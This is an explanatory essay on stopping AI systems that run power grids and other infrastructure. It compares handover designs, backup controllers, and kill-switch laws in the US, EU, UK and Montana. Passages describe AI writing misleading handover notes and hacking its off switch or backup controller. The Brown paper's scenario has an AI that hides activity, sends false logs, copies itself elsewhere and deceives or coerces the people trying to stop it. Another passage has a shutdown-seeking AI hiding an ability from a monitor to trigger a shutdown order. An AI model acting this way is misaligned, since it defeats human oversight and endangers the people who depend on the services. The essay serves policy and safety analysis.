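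Low-impact methods could still make a handover safer. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that agents in simple worlds avoided side effects even when the penalty used random other goals, so designers did not have to list every side effect. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting one message from the penalty. A utility could exempt the AI's handover notes and penalise everything else the AI does before it shuts down. The AI would then have little reason to leave helpers behind, but it could still put something harmful in the notes.

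Another proposal for making an exempted message safer is for people to agree to announce whether the AI's advice was good. The AI then aims to have little impact apart from making that announcement more likely. A control room, for example, might announce that it had run the grid by hand for two hours. This is safe only if the announcement has a reasonable chance of happening without the AI's help. A utility could meet that condition if it had a tested fallback, but not if its staff had forgotten how to run the grid.

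### Leaving the handover to the surrounding system

The alternative is to keep the AI's goal simple and have other equipment carry out the handover. Stolte and colleagues describe a driverless car that works this way. While the main driving system is working normally, it produces an emergency path and a maximum speed for each part of that path. A separate system called Safe Halt receives this plan and can use it to stop the car.

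A grid AI could likewise update its handover notes every minute and send them to a separate controller that reads the grid's meters independently. If the AI stops responding for more than a second or so, the controller holds the essential settings, calls the staff and starts giving up functions in the planned order. The AI can then stop instantly while the service winds down over several hours, which largely removes the conflict between stopping gracefully and stopping quickly.

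In the wind-down formula, this design lowers the cost of an instant stop. If the controller and the saved notes reduce it from $10 million to $2 million, and the AI does $1 million of expected harm an hour, the best wind-down time is zero. The loss is then $2 million, compared with $5.2 million for the best handover that relies on the AI. These figures are again invented, but the advantage is general. The equipment also protects a utility's customers if the AI's server overheats or a government orders the AI shut off.

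Designers could also put a three-hour delay between the AI pressing its button and being shut off. The press would raise an alarm, giving staff time to prepare. But the delay would give the AI a reason to look for a faster way to be shut off, and like slow shutdown, it would keep the AI running after it had shown a dangerous ability.

The separate controller can preserve only the functions that older software or people can still perform. If the AI had been running the grid with fewer reserve power stations than any human team could manage with, the controller would have to disconnect some customers, and the utility should decide in advance which ones. The AI's notes may be wrong, by accident or because the AI wrote them to mislead, so the controller should check them against the meters and be able to work without them.

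The backup controller must also be protected from whatever stops the AI. Fukushima's diesel generators worked when the outside power failed, until the tsunami flooded them. An AI that can hack its way to its own off switch may also be able to hack the controller. The controller should therefore run on separate hardware and accept only notes in a fixed format from the AI, and the AI should have no way to change the controller's software.

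## What laws and bills require before an AI is stopped

A utility that has gone three years without an outage may not want to pay for a separate controller and practised control-room staff, but the law could require it to. Rules on stopping AI can cover whether it must be possible to stop the AI and whether anyone must protect the people who depend on it. Lawmakers have focused far more on the first. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, finds few guardrails for AI in critical infrastructure and argues for adding them now, before they become too expensive.

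### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, addresses both questions, but one more fully than the other. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue a rule for large AI companies. Each company would need the technical ability to:

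- stop its model from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down.

The department must consider requiring a graduated set of responses when it writes this rule. These include throttling the AI, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving an operation that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. It must also consider the risk of such a measure disrupting critical infrastructure.

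A duty to consider requiring backups is weak, because the department could consider it, decide against it, and still comply. The rule would also bind the AI company, not the utility. An AI company can offer an earlier model, like the one Anthropic's customers fell back on in June 2026, but it can't keep a utility's old dispatch software working or its staff practiced in using it.

The emergency clause protects dependents even less. The secretary of homeland security may determine that a "covered incident" has occurred and order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The duty to consider disruption to infrastructure applies to writing the rule, and the emergency clause does not repeat it. A court might still hold that a proportionate order has to consider the harm it causes. But suppose a model is doing $5 million of damage a day and shutting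 it down would cost the utilities that use it $50 million a day. On a literal reading, a shutdown could be proportionate to the incident even though it would do ten times as much harm as it prevents.

After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that a later restart is possible. It must also notify operators and users as far as practicable, and tell them how the order might affect them. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so the notice could arrive at the same time as the shutdown.

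The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary then has five days to decide, and a request left unanswered counts as refused. A stop could last a week before the company gets an answer. In the earlier example of a hospital whose AI sorts scans, a week's stop causes 200 × 7² = 9,800 scan-days of waiting. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but the bill doesn't give the hospital a right to request reconsideration or to go to court.

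The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A leading general-purpose model would probably qualify, but a specialised AI for power grids probably would not, however many people relied on it, because the thresholds are based on computing costs and revenue. The department would have to update the definitions every year and could consider how companies deploy their systems, so it could later include such an AI.

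In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, which runs from the election until this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not become law by then, it will lapse, and Lieu would have to reintroduce it under a new number and start again in committee. It may have better prospects in the next Congress, because Lieu's party will control the House and Lieu will chair the party's caucus.

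### California and Montana

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which contained a stronger duty. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down promptly and, when doing so, to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This duty would have applied at the moment of stopping, where the Kill Switch Act has a gap, but "as appropriate" left much to the developer's discretion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, a decision that Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*. In September 2026, Newsom moved towards the idea with an executive order to advance the creation of a kill switch.

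Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 (SB 212), which is in force, applies when an AI controls critical infrastructure in whole or in part. The organisation that deploys the AI must develop a reasonable risk-management policy that considers a recognised standard, such as NIST's framework. This puts the duty on the right party, because a utility knows more than its AI supplier about who relies on the service. But the law requires only a written policy, and the utility can write it after the AI is already in use. The bill as introduced would also have required operators to be able to return the infrastructure to human control, but the final version does not.

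The Montana law's main purpose is to protect the use of computers from government restrictions, which it requires to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. That might make it harder for state officials to order an AI to stop, though this is an inference from the law's wording.

### A safe state in European law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the engineers' idea of a safe state. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't specify whether "safe state" refers to the computer or to what it controls. If it refers to the computer, the grid AI met the standard on the night of the blackout. Applying it to the grid would fit the engineering better and protect far more people.

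Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Suppliers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but they do not have to use that method. Article 26 requires an organisation to suspend use of its high-risk AI without undue delay if it has reason to think the system endangers health or safety, but does not require the organisation to keep the service going.

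These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI used in critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

### Britain's rejected shutdown power

In Britain, an amendment by the Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026), *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would let a minister order the shutdown of an AI system or a whole data centre. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that the AI had helped to compromise a computer network in a way that posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure. The amendment explicitly covers AI used by operators of essential services, but it does not require anyone to weigh the disruption that the shutdown itself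 would cause.

It would require data centres to hold regular emergency exercises to test whether staff can receive and carry out a shutdown order. A hospital that used a data centre would not have to practise working without it. Before reopening, the data centre would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Conitzer wanted people to learn from a shutdown before restarting an AI, and this rule would enforce something similar, but it would also make the outage longer.

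Another amendment in the same Commons debate would have done more for services that depend on other systems, although it didn't mention AI. It would have required operators of essential services to regularly test the security and resilience of the systems they rely on, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

The government rejected the shutdown power in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, reports its reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere. This objection is reasonable for a model that threatens the whole world, but less convincing for an AI that is damaging a British water company from a British data centre. In October the government proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's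 *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats.

### Guidance, and older rules that never mention AI

The guidance from CISA and its Australian counterpart, described in the previous section, is the most complete advice on protecting people and services that depend on an AI. It covers fallbacks, manual control and ways to bypass the AI, but utilities are not legally required to follow it. Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland secretary would act through CISA, so the agency could make some of this advice binding on AI companies, though not on utilities.

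Many infrastructure operators must follow general reliability rules, such as the NERC standard on backup control rooms. Another standard requires certified human operators on duty in the control rooms that balance the US grid, though certification doesn't prove that their skills are still fresh. The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators of essential services to plan for business continuity, including backups and disaster recovery. These rules apply whatever caused the failure, so they cover an AI that stops itself even if nobody had considered that possibility.

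### Why cutting the power is slow

Even where stopping an AI is lawful, it may be hard to do. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, concludes that US officials could not lawfully and quickly cut the electricity to an AI that had escaped its operator's control. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a* (2026) explains that power grid rules were not written for cases where an industrial site must be disconnected urgently because of what its computers are doing to people far away.

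Colgan and colleagues set out six steps. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly. The final column below, about what depends on the AI, is an inference and does not come from their paper.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail | Who else may lose service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the AI | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity | Nobody |
| 2. Revoke its credentials or take it off the network | Developer or cloud provider | It holds accounts that nobody knows about | People who use that AI |
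| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control | All the model's customers |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling or unreachable | Every tenant of the data centre |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet and data centre companies | One missed connection is enough | The same tenants, and others on the same links |
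| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power, or computers abroad | The same tenants, once backup power runs out |

In the paper's main scenario, a medium-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The AI gains access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and sends the firm false logs. The model's original developer has no control over the adapted version. If the companies involved don't act voluntarily, the realistic way to stop the AI is through the courts. Cutting the data centre's grid connection is a weak last resort, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Disconnection also fails if the AI can copy itself elsewhere faster than officials can find it.

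This supports part of the case for shutdown-seeking AI. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could make the earlier steps fail by deceiving or coercing the people responsible for them. An AI that wants to be switched off has no reason to deceive or coerce them, and it doesn't need a court order to shut down.

If officials need several days to get a court order, the delay also has an accidental benefit, because a hospital that hears about the case can use the time to prepare. A law that made shutdowns faster would leave the hospital less protected unless it also required a backup. A shutdown might even require a utility to cut off the data centre that houses the AI balancing its own grid.

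*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares powers to order an AI shutdown with the emergency systems that halt refineries and chemical plants. It warns that broader interventions cause more collateral damage, and it proposes questions for officials to answer before ordering a shutdown, including which measure would end the incident with the least disruption. The emergency clause of the Kill Switch Act could require an answer to that question. Officials would then also need to know what would take over from the AI, since even the least disruptive way to stop a grid's only balancing system may cause a blackout.

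### Who should decide?

The US government has shown that it can stop an AI without a kill switch law. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument about the June 2026 order. He argues that export-control law gave officials enormous power over advanced AI, but that no coherent legal framework governs when they should use it or what standard they should apply.

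The bills meant to fill this gap have drawn similar criticism. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act does name the homeland secretary as the decision-maker and list the incidents that would allow an order. It is vaguer about how much to turn off, leaving the secretary to judge what is proportionate.

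The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before giving an order, but the bill doesn't require anyone to consult the people who run power grids or hospitals. CISA's involvement partly makes up for this, because the agency works with infrastructure operators every day. A short call to the affected utilities would help more, provided they had an estimate, from a source other than the AI, of how much harm stopping it would cause.

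Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out the decision. These proposals contain even less about how services would continue afterwards.

### Would any rule apply to an AI that stops itself?

None of these laws, bills or guidelines mentions an AI that seeks its own shutdown, so how they would apply to the grid case is an inference. The table assumes that each was in force and covered the grid AI, and that the AI's supplier was large enough to fall under the Kill Switch Act.

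| Rule | What it would have required beforehand | What would follow the stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The supplier can switch the AI off; perhaps a backup | The supplier reports within 15 days if it was a covered incident |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer can switch the AI off | No duty to weigh disruption, as the developer did not order the stop |
| Montana's SB 212 (in force) | The utility has a risk-management policy | No specific duty |
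| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | The supplier assesses risks and provides a safe way to stop | The supplier reports certain serious incidents |
| UK amendment (rejected) | The data centre practises shutdowns | The minister may order an AI that is already off to shut down |
| CISA guidance (voluntary) | The utility has a tested fallback | The utility switches to the fallback |

It is unclear whether the blackout would count as a loss of control under the Kill Switch Act, a bill that defines this as an AI pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The grid AI's developer intended it to seek shutdown, but the utility operating it wanted it to keep balancing the grid. The blackout better fits another definition of a covered incident, which includes conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage.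 A regional blackout in January could kill that many people or do that much damage.

This classification would not help people left without heating, because every action the emergency clause names would stop or restrict the AI, which has already stopped. The list is not exhaustive, so a secretary might try to order a restart, but a hasty restart would defeat the purpose of the failsafe.

The bill could give a shutdown-seeking AI another way to get shut down. If a utility kept postponing a promised shutdown, the AI could cause a covered incident to prompt the secretary to order one. It could do this without hurting anybody, because interfering with a lawful shutdown order and hiding an ability from a monitoring system both count as incidents. The secretary could avoid rewarding this behaviour by choosing a milder measure, such as throttling, but a throttled AI may not be able to balance the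 grid.

The EU AI Act is the most likely of these laws to have made a difference before that evening. Article 9 requires suppliers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health and safety, and a supplier that had given its AI the goal of shutting down could hardly claim not to know the risk. But Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, and the grid AI may not count as one. In electricity supply, the high-risk category covers "safety components", which the Act defines to include components whose failure endangers people. That definition fits the grid AI well. However, a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that the infrastructure can function without, and on that reading an AI could fall outside the category because the grid cannot run without it.

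The reporting duty has a similar weakness. A disruption to critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible, so a blackout that engineers repair by morning might not count. Deaths or serious injuries would still count.

Before signing a contract, a utility most needs to know whether the AI seeks its own shutdown. The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to tell customers about foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health or safety, and this requirement should cover a shutdown-seeking goal. None of the US laws and bills discussed here would require a supplier to disclose such a goal, so an American utility would have to ask.
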